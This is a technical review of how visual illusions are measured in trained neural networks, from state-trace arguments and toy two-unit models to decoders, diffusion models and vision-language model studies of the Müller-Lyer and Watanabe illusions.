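G therefore depends only on J and rises whenever J rises, so every image must give a point on the same rising curve, whatever the target's size or surroundings. Ashby and Bamber (2022), in *State trace analysis*, credit this result to Dunn and Kirsner (1988).

The points lie on a curve whatever the response slopes are, though the slopes affect its shape. For example, if J = 1.6θ and G = 0.8θ, all the points lie on the line G = 0.5J, and an illusion that changes θ only moves a point along this line. The analysis therefore needs no slope correction.

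Two images are enough to break the rule if J is larger for the first and G is larger for the second, because no rising curve can pass through both points. Ganel and colleagues found this kind of reversal in their Ponzo experiment.

Many published dissociations fail this test. Stephens, Matzke and Hayes used state-trace analysis to re-examine databases of studies on reasoning and category learning. *State-trace analysis* (2020) reports that many dissociations that researchers had taken as evidence for distinct processes were consistent with one internal variable.

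### A dissociation from two shared units

An order reversal can rule out a single internal variable without ruling out a shared layer. Consider a network whose last shared layer has only two units. Let t be the target's size and k a signal from its surroundings, such as the circles in an Ebbinghaus figure. The activities of the units are

h₁ = t + k and h₂ = t − k.

Two output heads read these units with slightly different weights:

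J = 0.55h₁ + 0.45h₂ = t + 0.10k

G = 0.505h₁ + 0.495h₂ = t + 0.01k.

When k goes from 0 to 20, J rises by 2.0 and G by 0.2. Both outputs have a response slope of 1, so the corrected illusion effects are also 2.0 and 0.2. The illusion is therefore ten times as strong in the judgement as in the grip.

A target of size 30 in a misleading context (t = 30, k = 20) gives J = 32 and G = 30.2. A slightly larger target on its own (t = 31, k = 0) gives 31 for both outputs. The judgement is larger for the first target and the grip is larger for the second, so no single variable that raises both outputs can explain the results.

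Yet both outputs depend almost equally on both units. If t is 30 and k is 0, silencing the first unit reduces J from 30 to 13.5 and G from 30 to 14.85. Silencing the second reduces J to 16.5 and G to 15.15. Neither unit serves only the judgement or only the grip. The outputs have separate subspaces, as almost any two heads do at their last shared layer.

Both outputs would depend on the same units even if the grip output resisted the illusion completely. If the grip head gave both units a weight of 0.5, the context signal would cancel exactly and G would equal t, but silencing either unit would still disrupt both outputs.

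The order reverses only if the real difference in size lies between the two illusion effects, 0.2 and 2.0.

### A double dissociation from the same units

The same two units and the same heads can also produce a double dissociation. Let m be a second context signal from some other feature of the image, and suppose it enters the shared layer as follows:

h₁ = t + k − 0.89m and h₂ = t − k + 1.11m.

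The heads keep their original weights. For J, the contribution of m is 0.55 × (−0.89) + 0.45 × 1.11 = 0.01. For G, it is 0.505 × (−0.89) + 0.495 × 1.11 = 0.10. The outputs are therefore

J = t + 0.10k + 0.01m

G = t + 0.01k + 0.10m.

The first signal mainly affects the judgement, and the second mainly affects the grip.

| Target size t | First signal k | Second signal m | Unit h₁ | Unit h₂ | Judgement J | Grip G |
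|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 31 | 0 | 0 | 31 | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| 30 | 20 | 0 | 50 | 10 | 32 | 30.2 |
| 30 | 0 | 20 | 12.2 | 52.2 | 30.2 | 32 |

Because the second signal affects the grip ten times as much as the judgement, the results can't be explained by the grip being generally less sensitive to context. With only the first signal, that explanation would have been possible. But the double dissociation is no stronger evidence than the single one that the two outputs use different units.

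### When an output does not keep rising

The argument from order reversals assumes that both outputs rise with the internal variable. If J rose with θ while G fell, every pair of images would show a reversal, even with only one variable.

Dunn and Kirsner discussed the subject in a 2003 editorial in *Cortex*, *What can we infer from double dissociations?* In the same issue, Kadlec and van Rooij drew attention to a stronger pattern from the 1988 work, the reversed association, in which two measures rise together across some conditions and move in opposite directions across others. In the table above, for example, both outputs rise when t goes from 30 to 31, but J rises and G falls from the t = 31 image to the one with t = 30 and k = 20.

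Kadlec and van Rooij describe a reversed association as sufficient to infer at least two processes. That inference assumes that neither output changes direction as the internal variable increases. Ashby and Bamber give an example in which one output does, although only a single variable, attention, is changing. In the first of two tasks, people sort objects by one feature, so their accuracy rises as they pay more attention to it. In the second, two features matter equally, so accuracy is highest when attention is evenly divided. As attention shifts steadily from one feature to the other, accuracy in the first task rises or falls throughout, but accuracy in the second rises and then falls.

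Chatham and Badre show how the same possibility could explain a double dissociation in brain activity. In an experiment by Kaller and colleagues, people planned moves in a puzzle. A region in the left prefrontal cortex responded more to uncertainty about the order of the goals, and the matching region on the right responded more to how far ahead people had to search. But both difficulties might increase the number of moves people look ahead, one by a little and the other by a lot. If the left region is most active for small numbers of moves and the right for large ones, this single variable would produce the double dissociation. Chatham and Badre do not think this happened, but they point out that such an explanation is always possible with two conditions.

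Their remedy is to combine the two manipulations, which gives four conditions instead of two. In the example with two units, a researcher would test the target with neither context signal, with each signal alone, and with both. If J rises steadily with a single variable, the images must fall in the order of their J values, which are 30 with neither signal, 30.2 with only m, 32 with only k and 32.2 with both. In that order, the G values are 30, 32, 30.2 and 32.2, so the grip would have to rise, fall and rise again as the variable increased. Chatham and Badre consider such a double reversal too implausible to take seriously.

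The argument assumes that the effects of the two manipulations on the internal variable add together. If they can combine in other ways, the four images may fall in a different order along that variable, such as neither signal, only k, both, and only m. Each output would then need to change direction only once.

A more direct test is to find images that give the same judgement but different grips. A target of size 32 with no context signal gives J = 32 and G = 32, while a target of size 30 with k = 20 gives J = 32 and G = 30.2. If both outputs depend on a single variable and J rises steadily with it, equal judgements mean equal values of that variable, so the grips should also be equal, even if G rises and falls many times. Kopiske and colleagues applied similar reasoning to people when they compared grips for discs that looked the same size.

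Varying size and context over a whole range of values gives the strongest evidence. In the example, the points spread over an area. Ashby and Bamber show that one variable can produce only a curve, provided that small changes in the variable produce small changes in the outputs and vice versa, and no two values of the variable produce the same pair of outputs.

### Why the number of variables is not the number of pathways

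Ruling out a single variable is a weak test for a trained network. Its last shared layer may have hundreds of units whose activities can vary in many independent ways, so unless two heads have nearly the same weights, some images will almost certainly produce an order reversal. People's responses vary from trial to trial, so researchers need statistics to decide whether a reversal is real. A network with no random steps always gives the same output for a given image, so even a tiny reversal is real, and its size is more informative than its existence.

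Measuring more outputs can reveal more variables. With two outputs, two variables can fill an area, so a third would make no visible difference. With three outputs, two variables give a surface and three can fill a volume. In the two-unit example, any third head that computes a weighted sum must use the same two units, so its output can be calculated from J and G, and all the points will lie on a plane even though t, k and m vary independently. A surface like this would suggest, but not prove, that all three outputs depend on a narrow shared stage.

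Ashby and Bamber use a cannonball to explain why the number of variables does not determine the number of processes. The ball's launch speed has a vertical and a horizontal part. Its greatest height and its time in the air depend only on the vertical part, so plotting one against the other gives a single rising curve. The distance it travels depends on both parts, so plotting distance against time in the air fills an area. Yet one person might call the flight a single process because Newton's laws explain all of it. Others might count two processes, either setting the speed and setting the direction, or vertical and horizontal motion.

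Ashby and Bamber define two outputs as belonging to one system if any small change to one of the model's parameters changes both outputs or neither. Separate systems in this sense are close to functional pathways. They compare a single-system model of how people learn categories with a two-system model. Each model can produce a single rising curve, a bent curve, two separate curves or a scatter of points, depending on which parameters vary. Similarly, *State-trace analysis* (2014) reports that changing the learning rate of a simple recurrent network, usually considered a single system, produced plots with several curves.

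As with a point of divergence, whether J and G belong to one system or two depends on the kind of component. They belong to one system if the parameters are the activities h₁ and h₂, but to two if the parameters are distances along the directions that affect only J or only G.

The patterns that a researcher can find by varying only the images have the following implications.

| Pattern | Excludes | Leaves open |
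|---|---|---|
| The illusion changes J more than G, with response slopes unknown | None of the structures considered here | One internal variable, several variables in a shared layer, or separate networks |
| All points lie on one rising curve while size and context vary | Outputs that weigh size and context differently across these images | One internal variable, a shared layer with several variables, or separate networks that respond alike |
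| J is larger for one image and G for another | One variable that raises both outputs | One variable if an output can fall as it rises, several variables in a shared layer, or separate networks |
| Two images give equal J but different G | One variable with which J steadily rises | One variable if J changes direction, several variables in a shared layer, or separate networks |
| One context signal mainly affects J and another mainly affects G, with both outputs rising with real size | One variable that raises both outputs, and a general difference in sensitivity to context | One variable if an output can fall as it rises, several variables in a shared layer, or separate networks |

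Separate networks remain possible in every row because any network with a shared trunk and two heads can be split into two separate networks. Suppose we copy the whole network, then remove the grip head from the original and the judgement head from the copy. The two resulting networks share only the input image, and together they give the same two outputs as the unsplit network for every image.

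## How is an illusion measured in a trained network?

The examples with two units assumed a network that returns both a size judgement and a grip width. Most networks that researchers have tested with illusions return neither. An image classifier returns object names, and a denoising network returns a cleaner image. Apart from vision-language models, which answer questions in words, few networks can report which of two circles looks larger. Researchers therefore have to choose a quantity to stand for the network's response, and that choice can determine whether the network appears to have the illusion.

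Researchers can train a network to make the judgement directly. *Illusions in Humans and AI* describes a 2021 study in which Kubota and colleagues trained convolutional networks to match people's responses to illusions. The networks came close to the human judgements and sometimes showed stronger effects, but they had learned the illusions from their training examples. To find out whether illusions arise without such training, researchers test networks trained for some other task.

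### Reading the illusion from an output image

If a network returns an image, a researcher can look for the illusion in its pixels. Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2018), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Deceived by Visual Illusions*, trained three small networks on photographs, one to remove noise, one to remove blur, and one to correct for the colour of the lighting. They then gave the networks five classic brightness illusions. In four of these, the targets have identical pixel values but look different to people because of their surroundings. A network reproduced the illusion if the targets differed in its output image in the direction that people see.

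The denoising and deblurring networks each reproduced four of the five greyscale illusions, and the colour-correcting network reproduced three. In the Dungeon illusion, people see each target as closer in brightness to its surroundings than it really is. The denoising network reproduced this effect, but the other two networks produced the opposite effect. All three had the same architecture, so the direction of the effect depended on the training.

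The Dungeon effect in the denoising network disappeared when the greyscale targets were eight or more pixels wide instead of four. Human illusions of this kind also weaken as the pattern gets larger, but the cause in the network may be simpler. If both of its layers use 5 × 5 filters, each output pixel depends only on input pixels up to four pixels away, so the output in the middle of a target more than eight pixels wide cannot depend on the surroundings. Shrinking the pattern also weakened the effect, which is the reverse of what happens in people. *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), a follow-up by the same group, concludes that the networks' illusions may be quite different in nature from human ones.

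Later studies applied the same idea to larger generative models. A diffusion model produces an image by removing noise in many small steps. In *The Art of Deception*, Gomez-Villa, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran this process backwards from an illusion image and measured the targets' brightness along the way. Two identical grey squares, one on white and one on black, gradually came to differ in brightness in the direction people see. *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World*, an October 2026 preprint, measures how a network fills in a hidden part of an image. The test images include a line with a gap and versions with the line's two halves misaligned. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, a preprint from the same month, looks for human biases in a generative model's loss, the error that training reduces, instead of in its pixels.

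### Reading the illusion from a predicted frame

PredNet is a network trained to predict the next frame of a video. In *A neural network trained to predict future video frames*, Lotter, Kreiman and Cox (2018) studied the flash-lag effect using a version trained on video from a car-mounted camera. In this illusion, a bar flashed beside a moving bar seems to lag behind it, although the two are in line.

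In the test video, an inner bar rotated by 6° per frame, and an outer bar occasionally flashed in line with it. The researchers measured the angle of each bar in PredNet's predicted frames by finding the drawn bar that best matched it. The predicted inner bar was 1.4° behind its true position on average, whereas copying the previous frame would have left it 6° behind. After a flash, the predicted outer and inner bars were 6.8° apart on average.

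That gap is roughly one frame of rotation, about what we would expect if PredNet moved the rotating bar forward and left the flashed bar where it was. This is a sensible prediction of the next frame. It counts as an illusion only if we treat the predicted frame as the network's estimate of the present.

Researchers can also measure motion in a network's predicted frames. In 2018 Watanabe and colleagues reported that PredNet predicted rotation for Rotating Snakes, a still pattern that seems to turn. Kirubeswaran and Storrs (2023), in *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks*, repeated this test with a trained network that Watanabe's group had shared. They gave it 20 identical frames and calculated the pattern's movement between predicted frames with a standard optical flow algorithm. The coloured pattern produced rotation in the direction people see, but a greyscale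 version produced none, although people see that version turn too.

### Comparing internal representations

A classifier's output reveals little about the length of a line, so researchers often compare its internal activity for different images. In *Exploring Perceptual Illusions in Deep Neural Networks*, Ward (2019) did this with VGG-19 for the Müller-Lyer, vertical-horizontal, Ebbinghaus and Ponzo illusions. In the Müller-Lyer figure, a line with ordinary arrowheads looks shorter than an equal line with the arrowheads reversed. In the vertical-horizontal illusion, a vertical line looks longer than an equal horizontal one.

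On each trial, VGG-19 processed the illusion figure and two plain test items. One item had the target's true size and the other was larger or smaller. Ward took the activity in the last fully connected layer before the object labels and calculated the cosine distance between the figure and each item:

distance(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

where a and b are the two activity vectors and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The distance is zero if the vectors point in the same direction. Ward counted the item closer to the figure as the network's choice, and human participants chose between similar items. A curve fitted to the choices then gave an estimate of the target's apparent size.

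| Figure | Error in people | Error in VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Müller-Lyer, ordinary arrowheads | −16% | −37% |
| Müller-Lyer, reversed arrowheads | +22% | −5% |
| Ebbinghaus, large circles | −8% | +49% |
| Ebbinghaus, small circles | +9% | +59% |
| Ponzo, upper line | +24% | No estimate |
| Vertical-horizontal, vertical line | +1% | No reliable estimate |

Ward concluded that the network exhibited the Müller-Lyer illusion but not the other three. The result for the vertical-horizontal illusion is hard to interpret because the method barely detected that illusion even in people, who usually show it more strongly.

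A bigger problem is that the cosine distance depends on everything in the image. Ward could tell people to attend to the central circle or the horizontal line, but had no way to do this with VGG-19. The whole Ebbinghaus figure is always larger than the matching circle, which may explain why the estimates for both versions were too large. Ward points out that this can't explain the Müller-Lyer result, since the arrowheads enlarge the figure but the estimates were too small. Even so, the distance could depend on the arrowheads as well as the length of the line.

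### Training a decoder on plain stimuli

A decoder lets the researcher specify which part of the figure to measure. The researcher freezes the network, trains a decoder to read the target's size from one layer's activity, and then applies it to illusions. A linear decoder's estimate is

ŝ = w · h + b,

where h is the layer's activity and w and b are numbers fixed by the decoder's training. If the activity is h₀ without the inducing elements and h₁ with them, the illusion effect is w · (h₁ − h₀).

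*MindSet* (Biscione, Montero and colleagues, 2026, preprint) provides stimuli for this method in a free toolbox called MindSet: Vision. The toolbox contains image sets for 30 findings from psychology, including the Müller-Lyer, Ponzo and Ebbinghaus illusions and the Jastrow illusion, in which one of two identical arcs looks longer. Many of the ready-made sets have around 5,000 images per condition, and researchers can generate more with different sizes, colours and line widths. A file lists the properties of each image, so researchers can train a decoder to estimate, for example, the size of either the central circle or the surrounding circles in the Ebbinghaus illusion.

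For each of these four size illusions, MindSet: Vision provides the usual figure and a scrambled version with the same elements. The decoder trains on the scrambled figures. To test lightness illusions, a decoder learns to estimate the shade at the tip of a small arrow, which the researcher can later point at either target.

Biscione and colleagues tested 15 networks, including convolutional networks and transformers, on nine of the 30 findings. Most networks did not show the Müller-Lyer illusion, and the results for the Ebbinghaus illusion were mixed. Most showed the Jastrow illusion, though some estimates were about ten times the arc's actual size. Results often varied a lot between layers, and the main results for each network come from whichever layer showed the largest difference between conditions. Choosing the layer this way makes it easier to find an effect by chance, so the absence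 of the Müller-Lyer illusion is more convincing than the presence of the Jastrow illusion.

The Müller-Lyer result seems to contradict Ward's, but VGG-19 was not among the 15 networks. The disagreement may be due to the different measures or the different networks.

### Two measures of one layer

Jang and Sinha (2025) applied two measures to the same networks, which makes a disagreement between them easier to interpret. They presented preliminary results, titled *Do deep neural networks perceive contextual visual illusions?*, at the 2025 meeting of the Vision Sciences Society. The networks were classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Activity at the target's location increased with the target's physical size, and the surroundings did not affect it. But when Jang and Sinha decoded information from the pattern of activity across each layer, the deeper layers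 showed effects like human illusions.

It would be easy to conclude that these networks process real size and apparent size separately. But two measures can disagree in this way even if they use the same two units. With t for the target's size and k for the context signal, as before, suppose the units' activities are

h₁ = t + k and h₂ = 2t − k.

Their average, (h₁ + h₂) / 2 = 1.5t, rises with real size and does not change with context, because k cancels.

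Now train a linear decoder on targets without surroundings, so that k = 0. The activities are then t and 2t, and any weights that satisfy w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 give a perfect estimate of size. Many training methods favour the smallest weights that work, which here are 0.2 and 0.4. With these weights, the estimate is

0.2(t + k) + 0.4(2t − k) = t − 0.2k.

When k is 10, the decoder underestimates the target by 2, although the average activity has not changed. Other decoders that fit the plain targets equally well would give different results.

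| Image | h₁ | h₂ | Average activity | Decoder with weights 0.2, 0.4 | Decoder with weights 1/3, 1/3 | Decoder with weights 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 30, k = 0 | 30 | 60 | 45 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| t = 33, k = 0 | 33 | 66 | 49.5 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| t = 30, k = 10 | 40 | 50 | 45 | 28 | 30 | 40 |

The three decoders give the same result for every plain target, but one shows an illusion, one shows none, and one shows a large illusion in the opposite direction. These differences arise without a second pathway or even a second output of the network.

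The result also depends on the training images. If k varies independently of size in those images, only the decoder with weights of 1/3 is always accurate, and it shows no illusion. Training on scrambled figures could also prevent the illusion if the scrambled elements produce the same signal as the usual arrangement. If only the usual arrangement produces the signal, the decoder will not learn to cancel it from scrambled figures.

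Something similar could explain Jang and Sinha's results. Their decoding may also have used activity away from the target's location, which the other measure ignores.

### Internal effects that do not reach the output

An illusion can also appear in a network's internal activity but not in its output. In the preprint *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures*, Ranka and Chopra (2026) studied six diffusion models with 35 colour illusions. Each image contained two regions with the same physical colour that look different to people. They measured how much each model's internal activity differed between the two regions.

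In the model the researchers studied most closely, the difference was clearest near the middle layers. At three layers chosen in advance, it was 2.2 to 4.5 times as large as in matching images without the misleading context. The researchers then copied activity from the illusion images into the model while it processed the matching images. If the output depended on this activity, the copied signal should have changed the colours in the final image. They tested four models this way and found no measurable change in any of them.

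Three of these models have a U-Net design, in which some connections bypass the middle layers, so the output could get its colours through those connections instead. But the fourth, a diffusion transformer, has no such long bypasses and gave the same result. In that model, the next block of layers largely removed the copied signal.

The evidence that the transformer learned an illusion signal in training is weaker than the evidence that the copied activity did not affect the output. The sample was small, and one untrained copy of the transformer showed a difference as large as the trained one's. Ranka and Chopra also had to reconcile their results with those of Gomez-Villa's group, who had found brightness shifts partway through the diffusion process. They suggest that the shifts arise because noise destroys the context faster than the target.

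### Controls for any measure

Removing the elements that induce an illusion gives a baseline, but it also changes how much is in the image. In *ImageNet-trained deep neural network exhibits illusion-like response to the Scintillating Grid*, most of the control grids lacked the grey lines. Rearranging the elements is often a better control because it can destroy the illusion while changing little else.

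Lotter and colleagues used rearranged elements to test PredNet on illusory contours. In a Kanizsa figure, four discs with missing wedges make people see the edges of a square that is not there. In one control image, the discs were rotated so that their cut edges no longer lined up. For each unit, the researchers calculated

(R_illusion − R_control) / (R_illusion + R_control),

where R is the unit's total response to an image. A positive value means that the unit responded more to the illusion. The averages were positive in both layers they examined and for all three types of unit, against two different controls, but only six of the twelve were statistically significant.

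Reversing the inducing elements separates an illusion from the general effect of having something around the target. In Ward's results for the Ebbinghaus figure, VGG-19's errors on the two versions were +49% and +59%, each 5 percentage points from their midpoint of +54%. The surroundings therefore had a large general effect, plus a small one in the direction of the human illusion. In people, the midpoint was close to zero and each version differed from it by 8.5 points. This comparison still needs a control with the elements rearranged, because large and small circles differ in more than their effect on apparent size.

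Testing the network with a real difference of known size shows whether the measure responds to the target at all, and gives the response slope needed for the corrected illusion effect. Without this test, a missing illusion may only reflect an insensitive measure. This could have happened with the Ponzo figure, where Ward's curve could not provide an estimate for the network. The slope also allows the illusion to be expressed as the size of the real difference that would produce the same effect. Ranka and Chopra report a peak effect of 0.66 standard deviations in their main model, which shows how consistent the effect was across images, but not what size of real colour difference would have produced it.

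Measuring an illusion requires several trained copies of a network, because training starts from random weights and the copies may respond differently. Kirubeswaran and Storrs trained ten new PredNets on the same videos. For the coloured Rotating Snakes pattern, four predicted rotation in the direction people see, one predicted the opposite direction, and five predicted weak motion or no rotation. For another illusion of motion, four predicted clockwise rotation and four anticlockwise. None of the ten predicted rotation for the control image, a symmetrical version of Rotating Snakes in which people see no movement, so that control alone would not have revealed how much the copies differed.

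Untrained copies of a network show how much of an effect comes from its architecture. Ranka and Chopra varied the strength of the Ebbinghaus and Ponzo illusions in ten steps, and the difference in activity in their trained model changed steadily with illusion strength. In untrained copies, the correlation was also about 0.95 in magnitude, but it was positive in some and negative in others.

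## Do different outputs of one network disagree about an illusion?

In the grasping experiments, one person gave two kinds of response to the same disc. The nearest equivalent in artificial networks comes from vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words. Usually, a vision encoder turns each patch of the image into a vector, a projector converts the vectors into a form that a language model can use, and the language model produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

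Researchers have found that these models may answer differently when the question about a figure changes, and that their answers may differ from what a decoder can recover from their internal activity. Several of the most relevant studies are recent preprints.

### Asking what is there and how it looks

Famous illusions appear in these models' training data together with their explanations, so a model that calls one Müller-Lyer line longer may be repeating what people report. In the preprint *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) tried to separate such repetition from an effect of the image. The study covers 25 illusions and two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with and without "thinking", a setting that lets the model reason before it answers.

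Watanabe drew 300 new images with varied colours, sizes and positions. Each illusion came in three versions: the usual figure, a figure with the inducing elements reversed, and a control without them. In the reversed Müller-Lyer figure, for example, the arrowheads make the other line look longer.

Each image was paired with eight types of prompt. One was a neutral question ("Which line looks longer?"), and one was a question about the physical fact ("Which line is actually longer?"). The other six began with a warning about appearances, the fact that this was an illusion, the kind of illusion, its name, the true answer, or a false answer, followed by a question about how the figure looked. With 300 images, three wordings of each prompt and 16 repeats, each model setting produced 300 × 8 × 3 × 16 = 115,200 answers, or 460,800 across the four settings.

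| Model setting | Illusion answers when asked for the physical fact | Illusion answers about appearance after the prompt stated the truth | Direction measure D after the prompt stated the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, no thinking | 13% | 71% | 0.55 |
| Haiku, thinking | 3% | 81% | 0.77 |
| Sonnet, no thinking | 0.4% | 89% | 0.81 |
| Sonnet, thinking | 0.6% | 87% | 0.85 |

The high percentages in the third column could be misleading. The prompt said that the lines were equal and then asked which looked longer "even so", which invites the model to name one of them. Watanabe therefore calculated a direction measure for the 13 illusions that compare two sides:

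D = illusion-side answers / (illusion-side answers + other-side answers),

counting the usual and reversed figures together. Suppose a model always answers "top". The illusion favours the top line in one version and the bottom line in the other, so half of the model's answers match the illusion and D is 0.5. If the answers always follow the inducing elements, D is 1. Answers of "same" do not count, so D gives the direction of the answers and not how often the illusion occurs. A model that answered "same" 98 times and named the illusion side twice would also have a D of 1.

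For Sonnet, D was 1.00 for the Müller-Lyer and Ebbinghaus figures but about 0.5 for the Ponzo figure. When the prompt stated the truth, Sonnet's answers also showed no reliable direction for the Jastrow figure. Biscione and colleagues found nearly the opposite in image classifiers, most of which showed the Jastrow illusion but not the Müller-Lyer illusion.

The false statements, which always named the side opposite to the illusion, provide further evidence that Sonnet's answers depended on the image. When Sonnet named a side, it agreed with the statement about 84% of the time on control images, but on illusion images it contradicted the statement and followed the illusion most of the time. The test provides little evidence about Haiku without thinking, which tended to contradict the statement on control images too.

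### Answers from recognition

The other 12 illusions had yes-or-no questions, such as whether a still pattern seems to move. Watanabe scored these by subtracting the share of illusion answers on the control images from the share on the illusion images, so a model that answers "yes" to everything that resembles a famous figure scores zero. Sonnet with thinking averaged 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.57) after the prompt stated the truth.

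For four figures, every model setting gave the illusion answer to the controls at least 90% of the time. The models reported a spiral in the Fraser figure even without the twist that makes its circles look like one, movement in plain versions of the Pinna-Brelstaff rings and the Ouchi pattern, and a triangle in a Kanizsa figure whose wedges faced outwards. Sonnet reported the triangle more often in the control than in the real illusion. The models were evidently responding to the familiar overall shape.

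Recognition and the image can both contribute to one answer. Under every model setting, the answer was that the control version of Rotating Snakes rotated, although people see no movement in it. But when Sonnet with thinking had to name the direction of rotation in the illusion images, it gave the predicted direction 99% of the time under the neutral question. Haiku gave the same direction regardless of the image, so it answered from recognition on Rotating Snakes, as it had on four other figures.

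The direction measure does not rule out every kind of recognition. A model that recognises the Müller-Lyer figure might also detect which way the arrowheads point and recall which line people call longer. Its answers would then follow the arrowheads perfectly, even if it estimated the lengths accurately. Stating the true lengths would not change these answers either, since people still describe the lines as unequal after measuring them. Watanabe accepts that the data cannot distinguish a human-like illusion from learned knowledge of how people describe these figures.

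The correct answers to the physical question have a similar weakness. The targets were equal in every two-sided illusion figure, so a model could answer "same" from knowledge of the illusion. Watanabe also included some images with a real 10% difference but no inducing elements, and Sonnet chose the larger side in at least 99% of calls. This shows that Sonnet can detect the difference in a plain image, but its answers about the illusion figures may still come from recognition.

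In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) tested older models with figures that resemble illusions but have a real difference, such as Müller-Lyer arrows with plainly unequal shafts. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro treated most of these figures as illusions, and nearly all of them when the prompt called the image a visual illusion. Ullman suggests that the models were matching each image to similar ones from training.

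In *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025) asked models and people separate questions about the actual and apparent features of illusions. On genuine illusions, GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 75% of images, compared with 62.5% for people. The researchers then altered the figures so that the target that normally only looks larger really was larger. They scored each model only on altered figures whose genuine versions it had answered correctly. On the altered figures, GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 14% of images, compared with 100% for people. For another 81%, GPT-4o was right about the apparent feature but wrong about the actual one.

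Without the inducing elements, GPT-4o's score on the altered figures rose to 52%, so the familiar layout was part of the problem. Claude 3.5 scored 0% with the inducing elements and only 12% without them. It often failed to report the real difference even in plain images, so recognition is a less convincing explanation for its errors. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) found the same tendency in many models, which kept their answer to a classic illusion after a change to the image had made it wrong.

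Sonnet 5.5 detects plain differences much better than Claude 3.5 did. Watanabe's images do not test whether it still detects those differences among inducing elements, which matters more for these illusions.

### Two questions to one output

Even if Sonnet's answers about fact and appearance both come from the image, they are still two tasks performed through one text output. The question is part of the network's input, and changing it can change how the network uses the same information.

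In the two-unit example, equal weights cancelled the signal from the surroundings, while slightly unequal weights left some of it. The network might weight the units equally when asked about physical size and unequally when asked about appearance. Only the answer about appearance would then show the illusion, even though both answers would depend on the same units and come from the same output.

*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) explains that in most current vision-language models, the image tokens come before the question and each token can draw only on earlier ones. The activity at the image tokens is therefore identical for both questions in every layer of the language model, and the two computations can differ only at the question and answer tokens. They might draw on separate subspaces of the image activity, but different answers are not enough to show that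 they do.

A person who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines will also say that they are equal in length but look unequal. Nobody takes this as evidence of a separate visual stream for action, because it only shows that what the person knows differs from how the lines look. The comparison with hand movements was meant to test whether such a stream exists.

### A less familiar illusion

A second preprint, *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues, 2026), reduces the problem of recognition by using a figure that few people have written about. The image has a short line inside a circle at the lower left and a column of 11 dots down the right edge. The line slopes upwards at 23.5° and would hit the top dot if extended, but people usually choose a lower one. Counting from the top, the 131 participants' answers averaged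 4.65, and only six chose the top dot.

Five vision-language models made errors in the same direction. They answered correctly when counting from the top in 2 of 299 trials. Four models never named the illusion in 80 chances, although Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 always named the Müller-Lyer, Poggendorff and Kanizsa figures. The models were therefore probably not recalling an explanation of this figure.

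The researchers looked inside one model with public weights, Qwen2.5-VL-32B. They generated 68 images with lines at 17 different angles and trained linear decoders on the vision encoder's activity. One decoder estimated the line's angle with an R² of 0.985 and an average error of 2.2°. Another estimated which dot the line would hit, and the researchers report its average error as 0.61 dots in one place and 0.71 in another. The model's own answers to the original image were wrong by an average of 4.2 dots when it counted from the top and 5.6 when it counted from the bottom.

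Watanabe and colleagues conclude that the encoder passes on accurate information and that the bias most likely arises later. The decoders show that the encoder's activity contains the line's angle. But the comparison with the model's answers is uneven, because the decoders were trained on correct answers in this exact layout and the model was not. The researchers tested each decoder on one image at a time after training it on the rest, but each angle appeared in four images, so the training set still contained three images with the same angle.

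The decoder for the dot may also have done part of the task. If the line always starts in the same place, its angle determines which dot it hits. A decoder can learn that relation from examples, even if the encoder represents only the angle and never extends the line. The model's error could then come from the decoder extrapolating poorly from an accurate angle.

Another difficulty is that the correct dot, dot 1, is at the end of the column, so any uncertainty can only move the answer away from that end. Qwen's average answer was 5.22 when it counted from the top and 5.40 when it counted from the bottom. If it had located one dot and counted accurately, the two answers should have added up to about 12. A model that defaulted to a middling number when uncertain would also answer roughly 5 from either end. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less consistent, with average answers of 4.30 from the top and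 3.97 from the bottom, which correspond to dots almost four places apart.

In an informal demonstration, the researchers gave the image to ChatGPT's image generator and asked it to add a star to the dot that the line would hit. In the new image, the line was at almost the right angle (23.3°), but the star was near dot 6. The error can therefore appear in a drawn response as well as a worded one, although this was a single image, and the system that generates images may not be the one that answers questions.

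### Reading the answer layer by layer

To find out where Qwen's error arises, Watanabe and colleagues used a method known as the logit lens. A language model normally multiplies the activity of its last layer by an output matrix, which gives every possible next token a score, and converts the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an earlier layer:

p_l = softmax(W h_l),

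where h_l is the activity of layer l at the latest token, W is the output matrix, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The result estimates what the model would say next if processing stopped at that layer. The method needs no training, which avoids one objection to the decoders.

The researchers supplied four alternative openings for the model's answer and followed the probabilities of the digits 1 to 9 through the language model's 64 layers.

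| Opening words | Leading digit in the middle layers | Final probability of "1" | Final probability of "5" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The line would hit the" | 1 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| "The line would hit dot number" | 1 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| "The topmost dot is the" | 1 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| "The number five is the" | 5 | 0.03 | 0.86 |

With the two openings about the line, the correct digit was the most probable around layers 35 to 45, with a probability of up to about 0.5. In later layers, the probability was instead spread across digits centred on 5. Watanabe and colleagues interpret this as the later layers overriding a correct answer when the model has to make a visual judgement.

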